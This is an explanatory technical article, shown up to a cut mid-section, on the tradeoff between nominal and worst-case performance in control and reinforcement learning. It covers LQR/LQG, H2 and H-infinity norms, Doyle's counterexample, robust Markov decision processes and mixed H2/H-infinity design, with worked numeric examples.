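# Nominal performance and worst-case design in control and reinforcement learning

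## What nominal and worst-case performance measure

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a power plant, by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. Reinforcement learning treats much the same problem, but its controller, called an agent, learns by trial and error. In both fields, the designer has to make an assumption about the disturbances the system will face. One choice is to assume ordinary random noise and optimise average performance. Another is to assume that an adversary picks the disturbances, within some limit, and minimise the damage the adversary can do.

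*Nominal performance* is the average cost or reward in the environment the designer assumed, with ordinary noise and no adversary. *Worst-case performance* is the cost or reward under the most damaging disturbance within a stated limit. The *nominal optimum* is the best nominal performance that any permitted design can reach, and a robust design's *nominal loss* is the amount by which it falls short of that optimum. Control engineers have long assumed that robust designs have such a loss. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, write that worst-case methods often cut nominal performance drastically, and that the tradeoff lacks a good quantitative account. In some experiments with learning agents, however, worst-case methods improved nominal performance. Explaining how both results can occur requires exact definitions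 of the two kinds of performance.

### A linear system and its average cost

The simplest setting is a linear system that moves in discrete steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The *state* x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the system at step t, such as the position and velocity of a cart. The *input* u(t) is what the controller chooses, such as a motor force. The *disturbance* w(t) is anything else that moves the state, such as a gust of wind or a bump in the track. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and the matrix B describes how the input affects it. A state-feedback controller sets u(t) = −Kx(t), where K is the *feedback gain*. With a large gain, the controller responds strongly even to a small deviation. This rule gives the closed loop x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + w(t). The loop is stable, meaning deviations die out, when every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude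 below one.

Each step costs x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t). The first term penalises deviation of the state from zero and the second penalises control effort, with Q and R as the designer's weights. When w(t) is zero-mean Gaussian noise, the long-run average cost is

J = lim (1/T) E[ Σ x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) ]

The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) minimises J when the controller measures the state exactly. Its gain is K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, where P solves the Riccati equation

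P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The matrix P summarises the future: without noise, xᵀPx is the total cost still to come from state x.

Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with noise. The measurement is y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t), where v(t) is sensor noise, and the controller that minimises J from these measurements is the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Its Kalman filter runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the state estimate x̂ in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The controller then applies the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −Kx̂. By the separation principle, a designer can compute the filter and the gain independently and still obtain the optimal controller.

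### Average gain and peak gain

For the comparison with worst-case design it helps to collect the cost into one output signal z = (Q^½x, R^½u), so that |z(t)|² is the cost of step t. The transfer function T(e^jω) of the closed loop then gives the factor by which the loop amplifies a sinusoidal disturbance of frequency ω on its way to z, along with the phase shift. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, give the two standard ways of turning this function into a single number:

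‖T‖₂ = [ (1/2π) ∫ trace( T(e^jω)\* T(e^jω) ) dω ]^½, with ω running from −π to π

‖T‖∞ = the largest value of ‖T(e^jω)‖ over all ω

The *H2 norm*, ‖T‖₂, is a root-mean-square over frequencies. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so under white noise of unit intensity the long-run average of |z(t)|² equals ‖T‖₂². Minimising the H2 norm therefore gives LQR, or LQG when the measurements are noisy. (The software documentation in MathWorks' *Interpretation of H2 and H-Infinity Norms* equates the norm itself with the steady-state variance of the output; the variance is in fact its square.)

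The *H-infinity norm*, ‖T‖∞, is the peak. Define the energy of a signal as the sum of its squared values. Then ‖T‖∞² is the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy that any disturbance can produce from a standing start. A controller with *attenuation level* γ keeps the norm below γ, which guarantees

Σ|z(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ|w(t)|²

for every disturbance of finite energy, including one that an opponent with full knowledge of the controller has picked. A smaller γ means a more robust loop. The guarantee is relative: a large disturbance may still cause a large cost, only no larger than γ² times its energy.

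The two norms can differ widely even in a loop with a single state. The loop x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t), with z = x and a between −1 and 1, amplifies a disturbance at frequency ω by 1/|e^jω − a|, which gives ‖T‖₂ = 1/√(1 − a²) and ‖T‖∞ = 1/(1 − |a|). When a = 0.9, the loop amplifies a constant disturbance tenfold because its effects accumulate, but shrinks one that flips sign at every step to about 0.53 of its size. White noise contains these and all the frequencies between them, and its root-mean-square amplification is 2.29, compared with a peak of 10. When a = 0.99, the average is 7.1 and the peak is 100. The peak is ten times higher but also narrower, so the average only about triples.

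When the cost includes control effort, the two norms also call for different controllers. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of x² + u² per step and u = −kx. The average cost is (1 + k²)/(2k − k²), which is smallest at the LQR gain k = 0.618, where it equals 1.618 and the H-infinity norm is 1.90. The H-infinity norm is smallest at k = 1, where it equals 1.41, but the average cost there is 2. The nominal loss is therefore 0.38, or 24 percent of the nominal optimum. The higher gain reduces the effect of a steady disturbance, but it also spends more effort on random disturbances that would have cancelled out by themselves. A designer who wants a compromise can minimise average cost subject to an upper limit on the H-infinity norm. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) studies the modern form of this approach.

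### Agents, adversaries and budgets

Reinforcement learning does not assume linearity. Its usual model, the *Markov decision process*, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* maps states to actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In the partially observable version, the agent receives only noisy observations of the state. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) shows that LQG is a special case of this version in which the next state is Gaussian with mean Ax + Bu and the reward is the negative of the step cost. An agent's *nominal reward*, also called natural or clean reward, is its return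 in a test without an adversary.

An adversary can interfere in several ways, which the linear equation helps to distinguish. It may apply extra forces, which adds a term to w. It may alter the agent's action before it takes effect, which changes u. It may give the agent a false observation y, which leaves the physics unchanged and does harm only through the agent's response. It may also change physical parameters such as mass or friction, which changes A and B. *Adversarial training* means training a policy or classifier on disturbances chosen to worsen its performance. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, for example, a second agent learns to apply these disturbances.

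Each kind of attack needs an *adversary budget*, a limit on the size of the disturbances. For altered observations, the limit is commonly a cap on the change at each step, and for parameters it is a range. Lee, Zhang and colleagues limit total energy. They add an adversarial term δ(t) to the random noise and require Σ|δ(t)|² ≤ Tε over T steps, so the adversary uses at most ε per step on average but can concentrate its energy in a burst. It can react to past noise but cannot foresee future noise. The problem becomes ordinary LQG when δ is zero and the H-infinity problem when the random noise is zero. To solve it, they first replace the hard limit with a penalty of γ² per unit of energy, so the adversary maximises Σ|z(t)|² − γ²|δ(t)|². A lower γ reduces the penalty and makes the adversary stronger. This is the same γ as before, now described by its effect on the adversary.

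The two measures are simpler for image classifiers, which have no dynamics. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it labels correctly when an adversary may alter each input within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel.

### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers accept a loss in nominal performance because models of the system and its noise are never exact, and a controller that is optimal on average can be extremely sensitive to the errors. They measure this sensitivity by stability margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is the extra phase lag that would make it unstable.

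LQR does well here, at least in continuous time. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, lists the guarantees: the gain in each input channel can rise without limit or fall by half, and the phase can shift by 60 degrees either way. Before 1978 it was an open question whether any such guarantee held when a Kalman filter's estimate replaced exact measurement of the state, though design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine had given engineers reason to doubt it. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, used a two-state example to show that none did.

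The system in the example is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w,  y = x₁ + v

The noise w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer takes the actuator strength m to be 1, and the Kalman filter uses that value. Solving the two Riccati equations gives a regulator u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and a filter that corrects both estimates by d times the measurement error, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

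Now let the true m differ slightly from 1. The stability of the closed loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, in which only the last two coefficients contain m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df  and  1 + (1 − m)df

Stability requires both to be positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). The designer can make f and d as large as desired through q and σ, which shrinks the margin towards zero. A worked version of the example, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), takes f = d = 10,000 and finds that an actuator stronger than the model by one part in a million destabilises the loop. Even with cautious weights, f and d exceed 4, so an actuator 6.25 percent stronger than the model always destabilises the loop.

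At m = 1 the polynomial factors into (s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1), where the first factor belongs to the regulator and the second to the filter. The two roots of the first factor multiply to one, so a large f moves one root out to about −f, which gives a very fast response, and the other in to about −1/f, close to the stability boundary at zero. A large d does the same to the filter. The filter also predicts the effect of each input with m = 1, so any error in m corrupts the estimate in proportion to the input. The next input is computed from that estimate, and as a result the actuator error is multiplied by both gains in the polynomial's last coefficient, which is only 1 when m = 1. With exact measurement no prediction is needed, and the polynomial is s² + (fm − 2)s + 1. Its last coefficient does not depend on m, and the loop is stable for every m above 2/f.

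Doyle also noted that the margins shrink as the penalty on control effort falls or the assumed process noise rises, although engineers had used both changes as rough ways to make a design less sensitive. Robustness to noise differs from robustness to a wrong model because noise enters the loop from outside, whereas an error in m acts inside the loop, and its effect grows with the loop's own activity.

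Doyle's counterexample rules out only a universal guarantee. Any particular LQG controller tolerates some model error, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) bounds how much in terms of quantities that vary from system to system. The tolerance also depends on how the noise enters the system. In Doyle's example, the noise w acts on both states at once. If it entered only with the input, assuming more of it in the design would restore most of the LQR margin. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues call their own discrete-time variant contrived, though they expect similar problems in any system that responds strongly in some directions and weakly in others. They also show that even LQR has no uniform margin in discrete time. The problem also occurs in real machines. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller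 that beats the LIGO detector's present hand-tuned controller on both performance measures has a poor phase margin.

Unlike a low average cost, a bound on the H-infinity norm also guarantees stability under bounded errors in the model. This follows from the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966: a feedback connection of two stable systems is stable if the product of their H-infinity norms is below one. A loop with attenuation level γ therefore remains stable under any stable unmodelled dynamics of norm up to 1/γ that feed z back into w.

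Learning a controller from data does not remove the weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler discretised Doyle's system, for which the optimal LQG controller tolerates actuator gains only between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value. They searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy had an LQG cost 8.3 percent above the optimum and was nearly as fragile, tolerating gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the nominal value. Lack of data cannot explain this, because they computed the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations. More process noise in training made the margins smaller, as Doyle's analysis implies. Randomly varying the actuator gain during training, by up to 40 percent in either direction, did help. Larger variations increased the margin but also raised the average cost on the unperturbed system.

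## The argument that robustness must cost nominal performance

In Venkataraman and Seiler's experiment, a wider stability margin came with a higher average cost. A short argument leads to the same outcome for any system, linear or not. It has four premises, in which "policy" also covers controllers and classifiers:

1. The nominal design attains the nominal optimum.
2. The robust design comes from the same set of policies and uses the same information.
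3. Both designs run in the environment that the nominal designer assumed.
4. No single policy is optimal on both measures.

N(π) is the nominal performance of a policy π and W(π) is its worst-case performance, with higher values better. No permitted policy has a larger N than the nominal design (premise 1), and the robust design is a permitted policy (premise 2), so its N cannot be larger. N is also the quantity that the test measures (premise 3). These three premises rule out a nominal gain but still allow a tie. Under premise 4, a *worst-case optimum*, a policy with the largest possible W, cannot also have the largest possible N, so it must have a nominal loss. Engineers also call this loss the price of robustness, a term that *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits to Bertsimas and Sim.

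The argument doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it may be tiny. It also establishes a loss only for an exact worst-case optimum. Training often doesn't reach that optimum, and a policy that is just more robust than the nominal design may lose no nominal performance if several policies are nominally optimal.

### Two optimal gains for one system

All four premises hold in the earlier one-state example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a cost of x² + u² per step. It is convenient to write the controller as u = Fx, so that F is minus the gain k used earlier. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = (1 + F)x(t) + w(t). Under noise of variance 1, the variance v of the state settles where v = (1 + F)²v + 1. The average cost is (1 + F²)v, or

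J(F) = (1 + F²) / (1 − (1 + F)²)

For −1 ≤ F < 0, the most damaging disturbance is a constant one, which the loop amplifies by 1/|F| on its way to the state. The output z = (x, Fx) is larger than the state by a factor of √(1 + F²), so the H-infinity norm is

‖T‖∞ = √(1 + F²)/|F| = √(1 + 1/F²)

This falls as F goes from 0 towards −1. Below −1 the controller overshoots, and the norm rises again. The two optimal gains compare as follows:

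| Design | F | Mean x² | Mean u² | Nominal cost | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | −0.618 | 1.171 | 0.447 | 1.618 | 1.902 |
| H-infinity optimum | −1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.414 |

A general formula that Lee, Zhang and colleagues use gives the nominal loss without computing either cost. For any stabilising gain F, with F\* as the LQR gain and Σ(F) as the covariance of the state under F,

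J(F) − J(F\*) = trace[ Σ(F) (F − F\*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (F − F\*) ]

Here Σ(−1) = 1, the squared difference between the gains is 0.146, and R + BᵀPB = 2.618. Their product is 0.382, the difference between the two costs in the table. Since Σ(F) and R + BᵀPB are both positive, any robust gain that differs from the LQR gain F\* has a nominal loss, however small the difference.

### Why the robust gain is more aggressive

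The H-infinity gain reacts more strongly than the LQR gain, even though its design is more cautious, because stronger feedback limits the drift from a steady disturbance without requiring more control effort in the long run. Suppose w pushes the state by one unit at every step. The state stops moving only when u = −1, so every stabilising gain ends up with the same control effort. By then the state has drifted 1.618 units with LQR and 1 unit with F = −1. The resulting costs per step are 3.618 and 2, which are the squares of the two norms.

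White noise reverses the comparison, because some of its effects cancel out without correction. Correcting every deviation in full (F = −1) raises the mean squared effort from 0.447 to 1.000, while the mean squared state falls only from 1.171 to 1.000. The loop becomes x(t+1) = w(t), and a disturbance of any shape costs exactly 2 per unit of energy. LQR's cost per unit of energy ranges from 0.72 for a disturbance that flips sign at every step to 3.62 for a constant one. Under white noise, LQR does better on average because its lower cost at high frequencies outweighs its higher cost at low ones.

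The game between controller and adversary leads to the same gain. In the penalised game of Lee, Zhang and colleagues, the adversary's best disturbance is proportional to x + u, the part of the state that the controller leaves uncorrected:

δ = P_γ(x + u) / (γ² − P_γ)

P_γ solves the game's Riccati equation, which includes the adversary's moves. LQR chooses u to minimise u² + P(x + u)², where P = 1.618 is the weight on the squared deviation that remains. The robust controller minimises u² + M(x + u)², where the weight M = γ²P_γ/(γ² − P_γ) is larger because the adversary will enlarge whatever deviation remains. Its gain is F = −M/(1 + M). As γ falls towards √2, the lowest level any controller can guarantee, P_γ approaches γ² and M grows without limit. F then approaches −1, the gain that removes the whole deviation in one step.

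Worst-case performance depends on which disturbances the adversary may use, so a gain that is robust against added forces may not be robust against other changes. If the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the loop with gain F is stable only while m < 2/|F|. The H-infinity gain tolerates an actuator up to twice as strong as modeled, and the LQR gain tolerates one up to 3.24 times as strong.

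### The Pareto frontier

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A permitted policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other permitted policy dominates it, and the nominal and worst-case performance of all such policies form the *Pareto frontier*. In the one-state system, the efficient gains run from −0.618 to −1, and mixed H2/H-infinity design selects a gain between these endpoints. Within this range, a stronger gain lowers the norm but raises the average cost. Outside it, moving the gain towards the range improves both measures.

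If a single policy is optimal on both measures, it dominates every policy that performs differently, and the frontier is a single point. Premise 4 therefore holds when the frontier has more than one point. A worst-case optimum on the frontier then loses nominal performance equal to the difference in nominal performance between the frontier's two ends.

### When a premise fails

Some experiments with learning agents report nominal gains, and in those cases at least one of premises 1 to 3 must be false. Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, since learning seldom finds an exact optimum. Even the best policy that Venkataraman and Seiler trained fell short of the LQG optimum. A robust design can beat such a policy, but at most by the policy's shortfall from the nominal optimum. Such a gain reflects how well each design was trained, and better nominal training would remove it.

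Premise 2 fails if the robust design can use information or memory that the nominal design lacks. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) discusses an agent with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other always 0. An agent that cannot observe its rewards never learns which action is better, and choosing at random gives it an average of 0.5 per step. An agent that can observe them knows after one try which action to repeat. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each step's reward count 90 percent as much as the previous step's, the expected total is 5 for the first agent and 9.5 for the second. These totals are the same whether an adversary or a fair coin decides which action gives the reward. A robust agent that observes its rewards would therefore outperform a nominal agent that does not, even without an adversary, because of the information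 it has and not because of its training objective.

Premise 3 fails when the nominal model is wrong. Suppose the designer of the one-state system assumed white noise, but successive disturbances in fact have a correlation of ρ, as gusts of wind might. The H-infinity gain still costs 2, since its cost depends only on the energy of the disturbance. The cost of the LQR gain becomes

1.618 × (1 + 0.382ρ) / (1 − 0.382ρ)

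This exceeds 2 once ρ is above 0.28. At ρ = 0.5, LQR's cost is 2.38, and the robust gain's cost is 16 percent lower. At ρ = −0.5, LQR's cost is only 1.10, and the robust gain's cost is nearly twice as high. The robust design therefore does better under a wrong model only if the model's error resembles the disturbances that the design guards against. A designer who knew ρ could also compute a new nominal optimum, and no robust design with the same information could beat it.

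Sometimes the designer knows that the model is wrong. Designers often merge similar states of a large decision process to make it small enough to solve, which introduces errors into the model's dynamics. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) plans for the worst case over these errors. This lowers the theoretical upper bound on lost performance by a factor of 1/(1 − discount factor) compared with classical methods, or a hundredfold at a discount factor of 0.99. The improvement in actual performance may be much smaller.

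If premise 4 fails, some policy is optimal on both measures and robustness can be free. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this depends on the details. An agent chooses between actions a and b without knowing which of two models is true. In model 1, action a ends the episode with a return of 1, while b achieves nothing and lets the agent try again. In model 2, action b ends the episode with a return of 4, and a achieves nothing. Each delay halves the return. Four simple policies give these results:

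| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 0 | 4 | 0 |

No policy can earn more than 1 in model 1, so the best possible worst case is also 1. If the designer's nominal model is model 1, "a, then b" is optimal on both measures, and robustness doesn't reduce nominal performance. If the nominal model is model 2, the nominal optimum is 4, while a worst-case optimum earns at most 2 and may earn less. Some policies that start with a and delay b still guarantee 1 but earn as little as 1 in model 2. The designer can avoid this extra loss by choosing the worst-case optimum with the best nominal performance. As Grand-Clément proves, at least one worst-case optimum is always Pareto efficient in such problems, but not every one is.

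Whether premise 4 holds also depends on the agent's memory. A memoryless agent cannot try a first and b second, because its choice cannot depend on which attempt it is making. Its best guarantee is about 0.93, which it reaches by choosing a with probability 0.87 at each attempt. If model 1 is the nominal model, the agent's nominal optimum is to always choose a, which has a worst case of 0. Premise 4 therefore holds for memoryless agents, with a nominal loss of 0.07, and fails for agents that can count their attempts.

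Even where premise 4 holds, the conflict is small if the adversary is weak. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some nominally optimal policy has a worst-case average reward within σH₀ of the best attainable, where σ measures the size of the possible model errors and H₀ is a constant of the problem. The proof also implies that a worst-case optimal policy loses at most σH₀ in the nominal environment, because it earns at least its worst-case reward there, and that reward is at most σH₀ below the best nominal reward. With larger errors, a nominally optimal policy can do badly in the worst case. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports three test models in which the nominal planner's policies had worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best attainable were 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

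### Computing the frontier when rewards are uncertain

Most early work on robust decision processes looked for a single worst-case optimum. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2006) instead computed all the efficient trade-offs, so that designers could see how much nominal performance they would lose at each level of robustness before choosing one.

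In their main setting, the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. There is a best guess for each reward, and the true rewards in each state lie somewhere in a polytope, a region with flat sides. The worst-case performance W(π) is the expected return of π under the least favourable rewards in these regions. Xu and Mannor maximise the weighted sum

λN(π) + (1 − λ)W(π)

for every λ between 0 (worst case only) and 1 (nominal only). They prove that every efficient policy maximises this sum for some λ, and that every maximiser with λ strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient. At λ = 0 several policies may tie, as in the example with models 1 and 2, and some of them may be inefficient.

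The computation relies on describing a policy by its *state-action frequencies*. For discounted returns, μ(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The possible frequencies form a polytope, because they only have to be non-negative and satisfy one linear equation per state: discounted departures must match starts plus discounted arrivals. The nominal return is the sum of r(s,a)μ(s,a), where r(s,a) is the best guess of the reward, so it is linear in μ. The worst-case return still contains a minimisation over the unknown rewards, but linear programming duality turns this into a maximisation. If the rewards r in state s must satisfy Cr ≥ d, and μ_s lists the frequencies of that state's actions, then

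min { r·μ_s : Cr ≥ d } = max { d·y : Cᵀy = μ_s, y ≥ 0 }

With this substitution the problem becomes one linear programme. The weight λ appears only in the objective, so the feasible region is the same for every λ, and for each λ some corner of that region is optimal. The algorithm starts at a worst-case optimum, where λ = 0, choosing the one with the best nominal return if there are several. It then moves repeatedly to the neighbouring corner that gains the most nominal return per unit of worst-case return lost, until it reaches the nominal optimum. Each corner it records is optimal for a range of λ, so a finite list of corners describes the whole frontier. The number of steps can grow exponentially in theory, though Xu and Mannor note that the method works well in practice.

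One test case is a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps running it at a cost that rises and becomes less certain with wear. The policy that minimized nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. Minimizing the worst-case cost instead raised the nominal cost by 11.7 percent, to 18.76, and lowered the worst-case cost by 12.3 percent, to 25.68.

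For each policy on the frontier, they also simulated 300 runs with running costs drawn uniformly around the nominal values. The nominal model was right on average, so premise 3 held. The policies near the nominal optimum had the lowest mean cost, as the argument implies. These policies scored worse than the others only when the score penalised expensive runs heavily. Even with a correct model, then, a robust policy may suit an operator who cares more about avoiding expensive runs than about keeping the average cost low.

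### Why uncertain transitions are harder

The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in which the agent's only choice is between two actions in state s₅. The safe action yields 5, while the risky action yields 8 under the nominal probabilities and 4 in the worst case. The process starts by moving to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. From s₃ it always continues to s₅. From s₂ it goes to a reward of 10 under the nominal probabilities and to s₅ in the worst case.

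Suppose the designer gives both measures equal weight. If the agent reached s₅ through s₃, the risky action is better, since 8 + 4 exceeds 5 + 5. If it came through s₂, the nominal probabilities must be wrong, because under them this path never leads to s₅. Only the worst case then matters, and the safe action is better, since 5 exceeds 4. The best action thus depends on the path as well as the current state:

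| Rule in s₅ | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 |
| Safe after s₂, risky after s₃ | 9 | 4.5 |

The rule that uses memory dominates "always risky". To find such rules in general, an algorithm may have to consider every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

Uncertain rewards cause no such difficulty because they leave the frequencies μ(s,a) unchanged. The nominal and worst-case returns then depend on the same μ, and the agent learns nothing about the rewards from the states it visits. When the transitions are uncertain, each model has its own frequencies, and the return is no longer linear in the unknown quantities. Grand-Clément reports that even maximising the equally weighted return over two models with different transitions is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves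 every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

The difficulty remains even when the search is restricted to simpler policies. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017) consider only policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and compare them on worst-case, average and best-case return. They note that the three optima usually differ. Their exact algorithm may have to examine every such policy, and with 4 actions and 50 states there are about 10³⁰ of them. They also propose a faster heuristic, which finds policies that are probably efficient but not guaranteed to be.

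*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) later described the uncertainty in more detail, replacing one best guess and one set of possible parameters with a series of nested sets, each with its own probability of containing the true values. A designer can then give less weight to extreme parameters than to likely ones and, under mild conditions, compute the optimal policy in polynomial time.

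## Mixed H2/H-infinity design

Mixed H2/H-infinity design looks for the cheapest controller that meets a chosen attenuation level γ:

minimise ‖T₂‖₂² subject to ‖T∞‖∞ < γ

T₂ and T∞ are the closed-loop transfer functions from the disturbance to two outputs, which control engineers call channels. In a *single-channel* problem, both outputs are the signal z = (Q^½x, R^½u) used so far. In a *two-channel* problem, the two outputs differ. For example, the average cost might penalize tracking error and fuel use, while the H-infinity constraint applies to the signal through which an unmodelled vibration feeds back into the system.

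Solving the single-channel problem for every feasible γ would trace the whole Pareto frontier. In practice, most methods minimise an upper bound on the average cost because the bound is easier to minimise, and the resulting controller may have a higher average cost than necessary. A mixed design can therefore lose nominal performance both because of the robustness requirement and because it minimises a bound.

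### Why the combined problem is hard

LQR alone can be solved with one Riccati equation. For the H-infinity norm alone, the standard method uses a Riccati equation to test whether any gain achieves a given bound γ, then lowers γ until the test fails. The combined problem involves both an average over frequencies (the H2 cost) and a peak (the H-infinity norm), and no single Riccati equation captures both exactly.

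The set of gains that meet the constraint can also be nonconvex. Pai and colleagues give an example with two independent states that each decay at rate 1, and a limit of γ = 3.5. One admissible gain makes the first state affect the second, and another makes the second affect the first. Their average does both, which creates a loop between the states with a mode that decays at a rate of only 0.29, and it violates the constraint. A search that relies on convexity can therefore fail.

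The exact problem may also require a controller with memory, even when it measures the state exactly. A fixed gain changes the response at all frequencies together, whereas a controller with memory can lower the peak and leave the rest of the response closer to the nominal optimum. The Youla parametrisation makes the exact problem convex by optimising over closed-loop responses instead of controllers, but these responses are infinitely long. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) notes that designers must either truncate them, which loses the guarantee of optimality, or solve a series of semidefinite programmes that may be too large to solve for big systems.

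### Bernstein and Haddad's upper bound

In 1989 Dennis Bernstein and Wassim Haddad replaced the average cost with a bound computed from the same matrix as the constraint. Their equations are shortest in continuous time, for a system dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w with noise covariance W and a controller u = Fx. Writing A_F for A + BF, the covariance Σ of the state solves the linear equation

A_F Σ + Σ A_Fᵀ + W = 0

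and the average cost is trace[(Q₂ + FᵀR₂F)Σ]. The constraint leads to a similar equation with one more term:

A_F X + X A_Fᵀ + W + γ⁻² X S X = 0, with S = Q∞ + FᵀR∞F

The subscripts 2 and ∞ mark the weights of the two channels. By the *bounded real lemma*, a stabilising gain F meets the constraint exactly when this equation has a positive semidefinite solution X for which A_F + γ⁻²XS is stable.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

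A_F (X − Σ) + (X − Σ) A_Fᵀ + γ⁻² X S X = 0

Since A_F is stable and the last term is positive semidefinite, X − Σ must be positive semidefinite. X is the covariance the state would have if extra noise of covariance γ⁻²XSX entered the system, so trace[(Q₂ + FᵀR₂F)X] is an upper bound on the average cost. Bernstein and Haddad minimised this bound, rather than the average cost itself, while enforcing the H-infinity constraint exactly. As γ grows, the extra noise vanishes and the bound approaches the average cost.

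They used Lagrange multipliers to derive a set of coupled Riccati equations that any minimiser of the bound must satisfy. They didn't show that every solution of these equations is a minimiser, but Pai and colleagues have now proved this for state feedback.

With two channels, a minimiser may not exist. Take dx/dt = −x + u + w, and let the average cost count only control effort. The nominal optimum is to apply no control (F = 0), which gives zero cost. Now let the H-infinity output contain both state and effort, and require the norm to be strictly below γ = 1. The norm is exactly 1 at F = 0 and below 1 for every negative F, so the designer can make the cost as small as desired by moving F towards zero from below, but cannot set F = 0. At γ = 2, F = 0 meets the constraint, so the robustness requirement does not raise the average cost. Pai and colleagues prove that a minimiser always exists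 once γ is large enough, and that in single-channel problems one exists at every feasible γ.

### Khargonekar and Rotea's convex formulation

Coupled Riccati equations are difficult to solve reliably. In 1991 Pramod Khargonekar and Mario Rotea showed how to treat the minimisation of the bound as a convex problem. In its modern form, the method allows any X that makes the left side of the second equation negative definite instead of zero, and replaces the gain with the new variable Y = FX. The constraint becomes

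AX + XAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + W + γ⁻²(X Q∞ X + Yᵀ R∞ Y) < 0

and the bound becomes trace(Q₂X) + trace(R₂YX⁻¹Yᵀ). Products of the unknown gain with the unknown X have disappeared, and both expressions are convex in X and Y together. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard software can find it. The designer then recovers the gain as F = YX⁻¹. In the earlier example with two admissible gains and an inadmissible average, averaging the pairs (X, Y) instead of the gains always gives an admissible controller.

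The formulation finds the minimum of Bernstein and Haddad's bound to any desired accuracy. Because the inequality is strict, the resulting gain generally approaches this minimum without attaining it. The formulation does not change the gap between the bound and the true average cost.

### The central controller

In single-channel problems the bound has a closed-form minimiser. In discrete time, with noise of unit covariance, the bound for a gain F is trace(P_F), where

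P_F = Q + FᵀRF + (A + BF)ᵀ M_F (A + BF)

M_F = P_F + P_F (γ²I − P_F)⁻¹ P_F

M_F is the weight on remaining deviations that appeared earlier in the game against an adversary. If M is held fixed, the right side of the first equation is quadratic in F, and completing the square gives its minimiser:

F = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

This is the LQR formula with M in place of P. Substituting it back leaves one Riccati equation for P:

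P = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

The resulting gain is the *central controller*. Zhang and colleagues prove that its P is the smallest among the matrices P_F of all admissible gains, meaning xᵀPx ≤ xᵀP_F x for every state x. The central controller therefore minimises the trace of P and any other bound that increases with P. Controllers with memory do no better on these bounds.

In the one-state system, A, B, Q and R all equal 1. The equations reduce to M = γ²P/(γ² − P) and P = 1 + M/(1 + M), with F = −M/(1 + M) = 1 − P. Eliminating M gives

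P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1)

At γ = 2 the right side is 4/3, so P = 1.758 and F = −0.758. At γ = 1.5 it is 1.8, so P = 1.932 and F = −0.932. The central controller compares as follows with the fixed gain that has the lowest true cost at each level:

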